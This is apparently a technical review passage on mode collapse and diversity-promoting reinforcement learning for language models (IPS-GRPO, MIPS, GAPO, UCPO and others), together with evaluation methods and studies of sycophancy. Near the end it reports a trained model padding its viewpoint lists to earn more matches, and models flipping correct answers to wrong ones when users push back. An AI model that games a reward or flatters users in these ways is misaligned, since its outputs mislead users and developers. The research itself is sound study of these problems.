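Suppose the model answers the weekend prompt with A (hike) 50% of the time, B (museum) 30%, C (cook for friends) 10% and D (last Tuesday's lecture) 10%. The valid answers earn 1 and D earns 0, so the average reward is 0.9. The updates to the four scores are 0.05, 0.03, 0.01 and −0.09. A's score rises five times as fast as C's, although both answers earn 1. By the time these updates have reduced D to 1%, A has risen to 69%, B has fallen to 25% and C to 6%.

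*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) derives this formula but overstates the result by concluding that collapse is inevitable, even with equal rewards and under any regularisation. If every answer the model gives earns the same reward, then $r_i=\bar r$ and the expected update is zero. A KL penalty also changes the optimum, and with equal rewards it preserves the reference model's ratios between answers. The paper also argues that an answer with a large enough lead can't be overtaken. But if A has 98% of the probability and a reward of 1, and B has 2% and a reward of 2, the exact update raises B's score and lowers A's. With unequal rewards, the answer with the highest reward eventually takes all the probability.

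Even when correct answers earn equal rewards, sampling noise can lead a model to favor one of them. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, point out that expected reward is the same however probability is divided among correct answers, so nothing in the objective resists drift. They trained a toy model with 20 possible outputs, three of them correct and equally likely at the start. GRPO concentrated on one correct output in all five runs: the first in three runs and each of the others in one. Whichever answer was overrepresented in early groups got larger updates, which made it more common in later groups. An answer whose probability falls to 1% appears in only 8% of groups of eight, so training rarely reinforces it.

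### Dividing the reward by the answer's probability

Sinha and colleagues' remedy, inverse probability scaling (IPS), removes the factor $p_i$ by replacing each reward with $r_i/p_i$. This is propensity weighting with the model's current probability as the propensity. Training treats the $p_i$ in the denominator as a constant. Putting the scaled reward into the formula above gives

$$p_i\left(\frac{r_i}{p_i}-\sum_k p_k\frac{r_k}{p_k}\right)=r_i-p_i\sum_k r_k$$

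The update is zero when $p_i=r_i/\sum_k r_k$, so the probabilities settle in proportion to the rewards. Rewards of 2, 1 and 1 lead to probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%. Here are the two updates for a model that starts far from that split.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Current probability | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Update from expected reward | 0.16 | −0.12 | −0.04 |
| Update from scaled reward | −1.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

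Sinha and colleagues prove that exact updates of this kind converge to the proportional split from any starting point. Their proof uses the fact that the multi-target loss falls throughout training. The scaled update is $(\sum_k r_k)(p_i^*-p_i)$, where $p^*$ is the proportional split, and supervised fine-tuning on the target $p^*$ would move the scores in the same direction. A developer who wants a 50/30/20 split can therefore set the rewards to 5, 3 and 2. The rewards can't be negative, and adding a constant to all of them changes the split, as with other targets proportional to a score.

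In practice nobody knows $p_i$ exactly, so the method, IPS-GRPO, estimates it from the answer's frequency in the group, with a floor to prevent extreme weights. For example, a group might contain five hikes, two museum visits and one evening of cooking, all with reward 1. Ordinary GRPO gives all eight an advantage of zero. IPS-GRPO divides each reward by its answer's frequency, which gives 1.6 for each hike, 4 for each museum visit and 8 for the cooking. After GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, each hike has an advantage of −0.65, each museum visit 0.47 and the cooking 2.33.

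### Tests of inverse probability scaling

The main language-model test used HypoSpace, a benchmark of puzzles with several valid solutions. The model had to propose causal graphs that fit a set of observations, block structures that match a view from above, or logical expressions that fit some inputs and outputs. The researchers could list every valid solution, so they could measure coverage exactly. They trained Gemma 3 4B with each method and averaged the results over five runs.

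| Method | Causal graphs | Block structures | Logical expressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.0% | 31.6% | 9.5% |
| FlowRL | 12.8% | 26.9% | 10.7% |
| IPS-GRPO | 43.9% | 90.0% | 60.7% |

These are large gains in nearly ideal conditions. A program checked each solution without error and recognised equivalent ones. The test sets were small (50, 50 and 39 problems). The comparison also leaves out the untrained model, so it doesn't show how much GRPO reduced coverage and how much coverage was already missing before training.

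Coverage on causal graphs depended heavily on the settings, ranging from 17.6% to 43.9% across five group sizes and three floors. The published result is the best of the fifteen combinations. With a floor of 0.2, coverage was 43.9% for groups of 16, 25.6% for groups of 32 and 42.2% for groups of 64. These results are more erratic than the trade-off Sinha and colleagues describe, in which larger groups give better frequency estimates but less stable updates.

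A small experiment on a grid is closer to the problem of many wordings. Two destinations earned the same reward, but 35 routes led to one and only 7 to the other. GRPO ended up at the destination with more routes almost every time, while IPS-GRPO kept visiting both. An activity that the model can suggest in many ways has the same kind of advantage as the destination with more routes.

The method also found more molecules than REINVENT, an established method for drug design. In one task with 10,000 evaluations, it found 1,580 distinct molecules that scored above a demanding threshold, while REINVENT found 418. Both methods ran with a filter against repeated molecular structures, so the scaling wasn't the only thing preserving variety.

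IPS works only with methods that learn from whole sampled outcomes, so it doesn't directly apply to reinforcement learning that uses a separate network to predict rewards, such as the usual form of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO).

### When answers rarely repeat

When every response in a group is different, dividing each reward by its response's frequency in the group doesn't change the GRPO update. In a group of 16 distinct answers, each has a frequency of 1/16, so the division multiplies every reward by 16, and GRPO's normalisation cancels that factor.

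Sandhu, Sinha and Liu (2026), in *MIPS*, estimate the probability in another way. Their method, Marginal Inverse Probability Scaling, is for problems in which many sequences of steps $\tau$ produce the same outcome $o$. The probability of the outcome is a sum over all those sequences, usually too many to list. But the rules of probability also give

$$P(o)=\frac{P(\tau)}{P(\tau\mid o)}$$

The model being trained gives $P(\tau)$, the probability of the sequence it just produced. A second model learns to estimate $P(\tau\mid o)$, the share of the outcome's probability that comes from this sequence. If 35 routes lead to a destination and each has probability 0.02, then $P(\tau\mid o)$ is 1/35 and the destination's probability is 0.02 × 35 = 0.7. If the second model is accurate, one sampled sequence is enough to calculate the outcome's probability.

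The first test used grids small enough that every probability could be computed. The table shows the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the trained model's distribution and the target.

| Possible outcomes | Group size | GRPO | IPS-GRPO | MIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 0.454 | 0.128 | 0.001 |
| 16 | 2,048 | 0.243 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 4,096 | 16 | 0.573 | 0.535 | 0.010 |
| 4,096 | 2,048 | 0.575 | 0.204 | 0.001 |

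A large group makes the second model unnecessary when there are 16 outcomes, but with 4,096 outcomes, frequency-based scaling stayed far from the target even with 2,048 samples per update.

Without the second model, the method divides by the probability of the sequence alone. On a grid with 1,024 outcomes and groups of 32, this change increased the total variation distance from the target distribution from 0.06 to 0.91. Propensity weights based on the probability of one exact wording fail in the same way.

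The next task was building molecules from chemical reactions. In 50,000 samples, GRPO produced one distinct molecule, IPS-GRPO an average of 17, and MIPS 45,794. MIPS also produced 70 high-scoring molecules that were clearly different from one another, compared with 18 for RGFN, a specialised method for sampling in proportion to reward. The average score of all samples was lower for MIPS (4.47) than for GRPO (6.54) because MIPS samples in proportion to reward and mediocre molecules far outnumber excellent ones. On evolutionary trees, all one million MIPS samples were distinct, but on average they explained the genetic data less well than the single tree GRPO converged on.

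None of these tests used a language model. Sandhu and colleagues assume a finite process with positive rewards, and treat any two outcomes as either identical or different. A developer applying the method to the weekend prompt would need a model of how likely each wording is, given the activity it suggests. Counting activities in groups of 32 would be simpler, since only a few activities are common.

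### Rewarding balance within a group

Anschel, Shoshan and colleagues, in *Group-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, also use group frequencies, but they add a bonus where IPS divides. In Group-Aware Policy Optimization (GAPO), an invalid response gets −1, and a valid one gets

$$1-\Big(f-\frac{1}{L}\Big)$$

where $f$ is the answer's share of the valid responses in the group and $L$ is the number of valid answers. In the group of five hikes, two museum visits and one evening of cooking, the rewards are 0.71, 1.08 and 1.21. They are equal when all the frequencies are equal. Replacing $1/L$ with each answer's target probability should therefore aim a large group at 50/30/20, although the researchers tested only even splits.

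The researchers trained two Qwen2.5 chat models to pick one item from lists of 4 to 12, then tested them on lists from new categories. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the average divergence from an even split fell from 0.43 to 0.06. The training also carried over to prompts without a list. When they asked 500 times for an item from a category, such as a city or a celebrity, the average number of distinct answers rose from 24 to 147. This count doesn't show whether all the answers were valid or equally common.

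Creative writing became more varied too. On eight tasks, such as writing a haiku or a joke, the average distance between vector representations of the responses rose from 0.20 to 0.41. The paper's text gives a larger increase than its table. The effect on accuracy is hard to judge from subsets of about 200 questions. On GSM8K, the school maths problems, the share of answers in exactly the required format fell from 83.5% to 77.2%, while the share accepted by a more lenient check rose from 86.5% to 90.5%. This suggests the model became less consistent about format, not worse at maths. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell from 67.5% to 65.6%, which could be chance.

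Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization (UCPO), Lochab and colleagues' method, starts from the objective. If $Z$ is the total probability of correct responses, $q$ is how the model divides it among them, and $u$ is an even division, the method maximises

$$\log Z-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(u\,\|\,q)$$

Both parts are at most zero. The first reaches zero only when every response is correct, and the second only when the correct responses are equally likely. So for any positive $\tau$, the only optimum is an even spread over correct responses. A plain entropy bonus has the same optimum if it is weak enough, but in the toy model, stronger bonuses also moved probability to incorrect outputs.

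The training code keeps GRPO's total advantage for correct responses and shifts part of it toward the less probable ones. Suppose three correct responses have relative probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. With $\tau=0.2$, their advantages are 0.83, 0.94 and 1.23 times GRPO's. This correction is small, and it disappears when every response in the group is correct. GRPO's advantage is then zero and so is UCPO's, however uneven the responses' probabilities are. Most groups would therefore produce no correction on an easy prompt such as the weekend one.

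The tests trained three models on 10,000 competition maths problems. The table averages five benchmarks, with ordinary accuracy shown as pass@1.

| Model | GRPO, pass@1 | UCPO, pass@1 | GRPO, pass@64 | UCPO, pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 41.8% | 39.7% | 74.8% | 78.3% |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen 7B | 47.4% | 47.6% | 79.7% | 83.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 34.1% | 33.9% | 68.4% | 73.2% |

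The smallest model lost two points of ordinary accuracy, and the others lost almost none. Training required about the same resources as GRPO. The next-best method, a bonus based on token entropy, reached 83.1% at pass@64 on the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, so UCPO's lead there is negligible. Pass@64 can rise without any new solution methods, so the share of equations in a correct solution that don't appear in other correct solutions is a better measure of variety. This share averaged 0.215 for UCPO and 0.182 for GRPO.

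"Different" here means a different text that reaches the same final answer. UCPO weights each text by the inverse of its probability. Long solutions have tiny probabilities that can differ by many orders of magnitude, so unless the code adjusts for length, nearly all of the extra weight in a group goes to the least likely text, which may just be the longest or the oddest.

### Several answers in one response

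Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, train a model to reason once and then give three answers. The reward is the number of those answers that are in the valid set, and a formatting reward discourages duplicates. The method doesn't require estimating probabilities, because a response that repeats its best answer gets a lower reward than one that adds a second valid answer.

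The researchers trained Qwen3 8B on three tasks: listing plausible diagnoses from a patient's symptoms (DDXPlus), writing short programs (MBPP), and answering trivia questions with some of the necessary background removed (a modified HotPotQA). They trained the comparison models to give one answer, then either sampled them three times or prompted them for three answers at once.

| Task and method | Correct answers | Tokens | Top-1 accuracy |
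|---|---|---|---|
| DDXPlus, one answer, sampled three times | 0.62 | 1,191 | 50% |
| DDXPlus, one-answer model asked for three | 0.67 | 695 | 42% |
| DDXPlus, trained to give three | 0.79 | 677 | 42% |
| MBPP, one answer, sampled three times | 0.98 | 512 | 29% |
| MBPP, one-answer model asked for three | 0.95 | 695 | 35% |
| MBPP, trained to give three | 1.35 | 235 | 49% |
| HotPotQA, one answer, sampled three times | 0.17 | 1,466 | 19% |
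| HotPotQA, one-answer model asked for three | 0.23 | 551 | 17% |
| HotPotQA, trained to give three | 0.27 | 544 | 19% |

The paper defines the first column as a share of the three answers, but the MBPP figures above 1 must be counts. Top-1 accuracy is the accuracy of the first answer in a set, or of one randomly chosen sample. On DDXPlus it fell by eight points, and it fell just as far when the one-answer model was asked for three answers, so the loss seems to come from the three-answer format rather than the new reward. On MBPP, top-1 accuracy rose by 20 points while the number of tokens fell by more than half.

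In one variant, the model states a confidence with each answer and is penalised by the squared difference between that confidence and the answer's correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong). On DDXPlus, this brought stated confidence much closer to accuracy. However, the confidence estimates the chance that an answer is right, not how often people give it. All three valid weekend suggestions should therefore get a confidence near 100%, whether the population splits 50/30/20 or evenly between them.

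*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Fu, Son and Bogunovic, 2026) rewards responses to contested questions for covering many viewpoints. Its method, OP-GRPO, has the model list viewpoints and then summarise them for the reader. A response earns up to 1.5 points for covering a reference list of viewpoints, up to 0.3 for keeping its viewpoints distinct, and up to 0.2 for correct formatting. The reference viewpoints came from ValuePrism, a dataset that a language model wrote and people reviewed, so the paper's term for them, "human perspectives", somewhat overstates the human contribution.

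On new questions from the same dataset, a separate model estimated how well the responses expressed the reference viewpoints. Qwen3 8B scored 27.3 when the prompt asked for several viewpoints. After OP-GRPO training, it scored 47.2 without that request, while GPT-5.4 scored 39.2 with it. On OP-Bench, an outside benchmark, Qwen3 8B's score rose from 0.337 to 0.428 after training, but GPT-5.4 scored 0.441. Part of the trained model's lead over GPT-5.4 on the first test probably comes from having learned what ValuePrism's viewpoints look like.

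### What the grader has to get right

| Method | What the grader needs | Result if the grader makes no mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| IPS-GRPO | A reward for each response, and a way to recognise repeated answers | Probabilities proportional to reward |
| MIPS | A positive reward, exact identity of outcomes, and a model of the routes to each | Probabilities proportional to reward |
| GAPO | The full list of valid answers | Equal probabilities |
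| UCPO | A correct-or-incorrect verdict | Equal probabilities for correct texts |
| Multi-Answer RL | The valid set, and a check for duplicates | One response with several valid answers |
| OP-GRPO | Reference viewpoints, and a measure of similarity | One response that covers the viewpoints |

Accepting a bad answer does more damage when rare answers get larger rewards. The earlier group had five hikes, two museum visits and one evening of cooking. If last Tuesday's lecture replaced the cooking and the grader accepted it, all eight rewards would be equal, and ordinary GRPO would give every answer an advantage of zero. IPS-GRPO would give the lecture an advantage of 2.33, the largest in the group.

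A grader's small error rates add up because there are many more bad answers than good ones. Suppose A, B and C always earn 1, and the grader accepts each of 100 different bad answers 2% of the time. The bad answers' average rewards of 0.02 each add up to 2 out of a total of 5, so exact IPS would settle with 40% of its outputs invalid. Maximizing expected reward would drive the probabilities of all 100 toward zero, because 0.02 is far below the average reward. Using group frequencies reduces the problem, since the lowest nonzero frequency in a group of 16 is 1/16, and a higher floor reduces it further. Both also weaken the boost to rare good answers.

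Wrongly rejecting a good answer does less harm under IPS than under expected reward. If the grader rejects 40% of cooking suggestions, exact IPS settles at about 38% hikes, 38% museum visits and 23% cooking. Training on expected reward eventually eliminates cooking because its average reward is lower. IPS therefore suits a strict grader better than a lenient one.

Ordinary GRPO doesn't group answers, so methods that do add the risk of grouping errors. If the grader splits hikes into two kinds, hiking gets too large a share, as it would under any target of equal probabilities. If the grader lumps museum visits and cooking together, the two share half the probability, and nothing stops museum visits from crowding out cooking within the group. A checker that compares surface form also encourages trivial variation. Puri and colleagues count two programs as different if their syntax trees differ.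 In their example of three varied programs, two convert both numbers to text and compare the lengths, and they differ only in that one stores the text first.

Fu and colleagues measured the effect of such errors. Their similarity model often matched several of a response's viewpoints to the same reference, so they required one-to-one matches and trained the similarity model on examples from the task. These are the scores of Qwen2.5 3B on questions with five reference viewpoints.

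| Similarity model | One-to-one matching | No such rule |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for the task | 54.6 | 39.4 |
| Off the shelf | 42.0 | 30.1 |

The same model scored 33.2 without reinforcement learning when the prompt asked for several viewpoints. Training with the worst grader helped less than adding that request to the prompt. When the researchers removed the reward for distinct viewpoints in another run, the responses kept getting longer after about 20 steps. They interpret this as the model padding its list to get more matches.

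A developer can look for these problems before training by sampling a few hundred responses, computing their scaled rewards, and having people read the accepted responses with the largest rewards. These are the rarest answers the grader accepted, and training will reinforce them most strongly.

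## Testing the trained model and recognising failures

Many benchmarks give a model one attempt at each prompt and check whether its output matches a recorded answer. This scoring rewards mode collapse on the weekend prompt. If the recorded answer comes from a randomly chosen person, a model that always suggests a hike (A) matches it 50% of the time. A model that suggests a hike (A), a museum (B) and cooking for friends (C) at the target rates of 50%, 30% and 20% matches it only 38% of the time, which is the target's collision probability. A developer therefore needs many outputs per prompt and a measure that fits the chosen target.

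| Target | Measure |
|---|---|
| Population frequencies | Total variation distance between the model's answer shares and people's |
| Coverage of a valid set | Share of the valid answers that appear in a fixed number of samples |
| Range within one response | Share of viewpoints whose holders find themselves represented |
| A requested perspective | Agreement with that group's answers, compared with agreement with other groups' answers |

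A good score on one measure doesn't imply a good score on another. For example, Wu and Bodhwani note that a model can change its answers when a prompt names a group, but still not match the answers that group's members give.

### Sampling, judging and counting

1. Before training, set aside some prompts, and people's answers to them.
2. Sample each prompt 100 times, in separate conversations and at the temperature users will get. Asking the model to state its probabilities tests a different ability.
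3. Judge whether each response is valid, and report the invalid share separately. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), a benchmark of simulated survey answers, flags refused and unreadable answers in this way.
4. Group the valid responses by meaning, without knowing which model wrote them.
5. Compute the measure for every prompt and every group of people, and look at the worst results as well as the average.
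6. Compute the same measure for a second sample of people.

With 100 samples, an estimated share of 20% has a standard error of √(0.2 × 0.8 / 100) = 0.04, or four percentage points. A model with a 20% probability of suggesting cooking will usually suggest it between 12 and 28 times in 100 samples. Halving the standard error takes 400 samples.

Sampling error also makes a model with exactly the right probabilities appear to miss the target. With 100 samples, its measured total variation distance from the target averages about 0.05. Averaging over more prompts doesn't remove this error, because distances are never negative and so can't cancel out.

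Coverage depends heavily on the number of samples. In five samples, a model that gives the three valid answers A, B and C 50%, 30% and 20% of the time produces 82% of them on average, while a model that gives them 98%, 1% and 1% of the time produces 37%. In 500 samples, both models average nearly 100%.

### The human baseline

Two groups from the same population will rarely give exactly the same mix of answers, so the developer can use the difference between them to judge what score is realistic for a model. Suppose 100 people answer the weekend prompt, and the population's answers split 50/30/20. If the developer repeatedly divides the 100 people into random halves, the halves will differ by about 0.11 on average. Fifty outputs from a model that matched the population perfectly would differ from one half by about the same amount. The sample sizes have to match, because 100 outputs from that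 model would differ from all 100 people by only about 0.08.

Correlations have a standard correction for sampling noise. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) split its respondents in half 1,000 times and correlated the halves across questions. If that correlation is $r$, the Spearman-Brown formula estimates the reliability of the full sample as $2r/(1+r)$. The square root of the reliability is the ceiling, the correlation that a noise-free prediction would reach. For differences between ideological groups, the halves correlated at 0.35, which gives a reliability of 0.52 and a ceiling of 0.72. One fine-tuned model correlated with a half-sample at 0.47, more than the other half did. The model's predictions have no sampling noise of their own, so this doesn't make it better than people.

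Combining several measures into one score can hide a clear failure. In *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), a second sample of real respondents scored 0.99 for matching the distribution of answers, and no language model scored above 0.90. Yet eight language-model set-ups beat the average second human sample on the overall score. Two of the other measures in that score varied so much between real samples of 100 people that a model could outscore people on them.

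### Coverage when nobody can list the valid answers

For stories and ideas, a sample of human texts can represent the set of valid responses. In *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, Yang, Wenger and So (2026) represented each response as a point and drew a neighbourhood of the same size around each human response. Coverage is the share of human responses with a model output in their neighbourhood. The in-boundary rate is the share of model outputs that fall in at least one neighbourhood. The figures in the table are averages over five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and 50 random splits of the human data.

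| Source | Uses for objects: coverage | Uses for objects: in boundary | Harry Potter fan fiction: coverage | Harry Potter fan fiction: in boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models, temperature 0.3 | 20.8% | 97.1% | 39.9% | 97.3% |
| Models, temperature 1 | 49.5% | 91.7% | 53.4% | 95.9% |
| Other people | 88.9% | 90.0% | 88.5% | 89.9% |

The models most often missed unusual human responses, such as fan fiction with characters from outside the Harry Potter world. Yang and colleagues describe outputs outside the boundary as arguably less useful, but people's responses fell outside it more often than the models' did. A higher share of responses inside the boundary than people achieve is therefore more likely to indicate narrowness than quality. The boundary also can't replace a judgement of validity. The paper's illustration puts using a rope as a lash outside the boundary, although a rope can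 be used that way.

### Views within one response

*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) adapts the OvertonBench test to statements meant to bridge political divides. A program groups simulated lawmakers by how they voted, and each lawmaker rates from 1 to 5 how well the statement represents their perspective. A group counts as covered if its average rating is at least 3.75. The same steps would work with real users for any response that should present several views.

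Whether a group counts as covered depends on the threshold. If five members give ratings of 5, 5, 5, 2 and 2, the average is 3.8, so the group is covered at a threshold of 3.75 but not at 4, the value Fu and colleagues used for OP-Bench. They also changed the judge's question. The original question was whether the whole response matched a user's view, which often favoured responses that took one side. The new question was whether the response contained at least one perspective that matched. Scores from the two versions aren't comparable.

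A coverage score can only rise as a response adds views. Stray and colleagues point out that adding one group's view can lower another group's approval, and that longer responses are harder to read, so approval and length are worth measuring too.

### New wording with the same content

A model can repeat one idea in different words. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected 30 responses from each of 18 models to each of 279 open-ended prompts and compared them on 25 measures of content, vocabulary, grammar, layout and style. The table shows average distances between pairs of responses, where 0 means identical. In random pairs, the two responses can come from different prompts as well as different models.

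| Measure | Same model, same prompt | Different models, same prompt | Random pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared word sequences (BLEU) | 0.837 | 0.939 | 0.992 |
| Sentences matched by meaning | 0.263 | 0.321 | 0.559 |
| Vectors for whole responses | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 |

Two answers from one model to the same prompt differ in their word sequences almost as much as answers to unrelated prompts do, but their whole-response vectors are nearly identical.

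Schaeffer and colleagues also found that two answers to a prompt can have similar whole-response vectors even when their content differs. Eight annotators rated 90 pairs of responses, with three ratings per pair. Their ratings of similarity in meaning correlated at 0.42 with vector similarity and at 0.61 with sentence matching. One pair had a vector similarity of 0.85, but annotators rated it 3 out of 5 for similarity of meaning and 1 out of 5 for form. The sample is small, and the researchers had edited some pairs to vary their form, but the results still favour checking sentences or individual suggestions over relying on one similarity score.

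Comparing different models can also give the wrong impression of how varied a single model's responses are. Between 2024 and 2026, in five families of open models, a model's own responses became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, while different models became less alike on 14 of 21. The models also changed in size and design, so the trend has no single known cause. A user who talks to only one model gets the repetition without the benefit of the differences between models.

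### Wrong answers that look like variety

Suppose an instruction has three valid answers. Of 100 samples, 80 are valid and cover all three answers, while the other 20 are invalid and all different. Counting distinct answers gives 23, although a perfect model would produce only 3. If a judge removes the invalid responses but wrongly accepts a tenth of them, the count is still 5. Accepted answers that appear only once or twice therefore need a second check.

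Training can also make a model vary its answers to questions with one right answer, and average accuracy may not reveal this. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 factual questions right every time and the other 30 wrong every time. After training, it gets each question right 70% of the time. Its average accuracy is still 70%, but it no longer answers any of the questions reliably.

Asking the model each question repeatedly reveals unstable answers. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) used this method to study a different cause of instability, irrelevant text in the prompt, with 20 trials that included the text and 20 that didn't. The text's effect on each question was fairly consistent across random halves of the trials, with an average correlation of 0.73 on MMLU-Pro. The effects were almost uncorrelated between models, so a developer can't use one model's unstable questions to predict another's.

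### Exaggerated and flattened groups

A model can exaggerate the differences between groups, which is a form of stereotyping, or make the groups too similar. Comparing the spread of the model's group averages with the spread in survey data tests for both, but sampling error has to be subtracted from the survey's spread first. Suppose the true share of people who prefer museums varies across groups with a standard deviation of 8 points, and the survey has about 60 people per group. Sampling error of about 6 points raises the measured standard deviation to √(8² + 6²) = 10. Without the correction, a model with the right variation would seem to understate the differences between groups by a fifth.

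*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) corrects for this by splitting each society's respondents into halves and taking the square root of the covariance between the halves, which keeps only the variation they share. Even after this correction, the models varied too little between cultures. A model that swapped two groups' answers would still pass this test, because the amount of variation would be the same.

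### Sycophancy after group alignment

Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, trained models to answer like a particular group and then measured what else changed. They made 156 versions by combining four chat models, 13 American demographic groups and three methods (naming the group in the prompt, supervised fine-tuning, and DPO). The training data came from Pew surveys. For each question, the preferred reply argued for the group's most common answer and the rejected reply argued for another.

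The main score was how often the model's preferred answer was the group's most common one. These are averages over the four models.

| Group | Before training | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 40.5% | 53.4% |
| Republicans | 34.9% | 41.7% |
| Women | 39.0% | 48.2% |
| Men | 40.8% | 43.6% |

The average over all 13 groups rose from about 40% to 47%, but it doesn't show that the gap between Democrats and Republicans doubled. The effect of training was specific to the target group. On questions where two groups' most common answers differed, DPO models picked the target group's answer 40.6% of the time when trained for that group and 28.0% of the time when trained for another. Before training, the rate was 29.1%.

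This score can't detect stereotyping. If one group's answers split 80/10/10 across options A, B and C, and another's split 40/35/25, a model that always answers A gets full marks for both. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their training data discard all disagreement within a group.

To measure sycophancy, the researchers used factual questions and 200 Reddit posts per demographic category. The posters had asked whether they had behaved badly, and other users had decided that they had. None of the test prompts named a group. On a five-point scale of how strongly a response affirmed the poster, models aligned with Democrats scored 0.26 to 0.34 higher than models aligned with Republicans. But alignment with Democrats made models less accepting of the poster's account of the conflict and less likely to abandon a correct answer when challenged.

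Averaging these opposite changes hides them. For 9 of the 52 DPO versions, the average of the seven sycophancy measures barely changed, although at least one measure changed by more than a standard deviation. Combined accuracy also hid answers that got worse. For three of the four models, it rose after a user asked "Are you sure?", even though 7% to 16% of answers on average changed from right to wrong.

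DPO improved the match with the group more than supervised fine-tuning did in 83% of comparisons, and usually changed other behaviour less. With OLMo 3, misleading hints from the user lowered accuracy by 11.9 points after supervised fine-tuning and by 4.2 points after DPO.

These results come from small models, and the researchers trained each version only once. A change in affirmation may also have a cause other than sycophancy. Zhao and colleagues point out that a model may simply judge a family conflict differently after learning one group's views on family duties.

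### Using other people's perspectives to reduce sycophancy

*Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses several perspectives to make a model less likely to side with the user. Its method, PlurPO, has four steps.

1. The model names people affected by the conflict that the user describes, and keeps the three most relevant.
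2. It writes ten candidate responses, some of them from those people's points of view.
3. A frozen copy of the model plays each affected person and the user. Each of them accepts or vetoes a response, depending on whether it endorses or criticises what the user did.
4. Training favours responses that everyone accepts over responses that anyone vetoes.

| Test | Before | After PlurPO |
|---|---|---|
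| General advice: gap from the human endorsement rate | 17.8 points | 8.0 points |
| Stated intentions to cause harm: endorsement rate | 34.4% | 3.4% |
| Reddit authors judged to be in the wrong: model clears them | 75.0% | 34.1% |
| One conflict told by each side: model clears both | 62.9% | 26.6% |

The ideal value in every row is zero. For harmful intentions, the drop in the endorsement rate exaggerates the drop in endorsements, because the rate counts only responses that explicitly endorse or criticise the user. Qwen3 8B did one or the other in 15.7% of its responses before training and 85.5% after. Multiplying these shares by the rates in the table shows that explicit endorsements fell from about 54 to 29 per 1,000 responses. Most of the improvement in the rate comes from the model criticising harmful plans that it used to leave unjudged, and this criticism may well be what users need.

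PlurPO also blamed more of the Reddit posters whom other users had judged not to be at fault. The researchers acknowledge that, because the model simulates the affected people, its stereotypes about them can affect the training.

### Rater groups, scales and aggregation

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five responses to prompts about gender on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, giving 27,375 ratings. Raters disagreed in 85.3% of cases. Men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher on emotional awareness than White participants did. The 18% and 44% figures come from a regression on ordered ratings, so they probably describe odds rather than average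 scores.

The researchers then used DPO to train seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on different versions of the data. GPT-4o mini scored the results.

| Toxicity ratings used for training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| All ratings, five-point scale | −0.242 |
| All ratings, three-point scale | −0.225 |
| All ratings, two-point scale without neutral ratings | −0.198 |
| Average rating for each response | −0.229 |
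| Majority rating | −0.158 |
| First rater only | −0.146 |
| Only responses on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement among raters contains useful information, because keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than using the majority rating. The amount of data explains some of the differences between methods, since raters fully agreed on few responses. It doesn't explain all of them, because averaging the ratings worked much better than using only the first rater's, even though both leave one rating per response. But averaging erases disagreement, and it did almost as well as keeping every rating. The experiment therefore supports using information from all raters, but gives little evidence that a model has to learn how they disagree.

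The raters' gender, politics and race had smaller effects. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. Emotional awareness scores were 0.049 higher after training on liberals' ratings than on conservatives', and 0.046 higher after training on White participants' ratings than on Black participants'. GPT-4o mini was the only judge of these outputs, so the differences may partly reflect which groups' standards its scoring matches.

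### Why the three studies reach different conclusions

Ali and colleagues conclude that feedback from a group changes the intended quality without side effects, while Zhao and colleagues find side effects that differ by group. Ali and colleagues base their conclusion on a lack of significant differences between groups on only two qualities. Compared with no training, the side effects were clear. Training on toxicity ratings alone raised emotional awareness by 0.068, nearly as much as the 0.083 increase from training on emotional-awareness ratings.

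The two sycophancy studies differ in whose views they add. PlurPO adds the interests of people whom the user's action affects, which gives the model reasons to disagree with the user. Zhao and colleagues add one group's most common opinions, which may agree or disagree with a particular user. In Zhao and colleagues' Reddit test, every poster was in the wrong, so a model that criticised everyone would have seemed the least sycophantic. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' Reddit test included posters who had done nothing wrong, so it could detect excessive criticism.

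None of the three studies measured the spread of answers to a single prompt. Ali and colleagues always took the most probable token, Zhao and colleagues scored only the preferred survey answer, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues calculated endorsement rates across prompts. A developer using any of these methods would still need to sample several responses to each prompt to find out whether the model suggests anything besides a hike.
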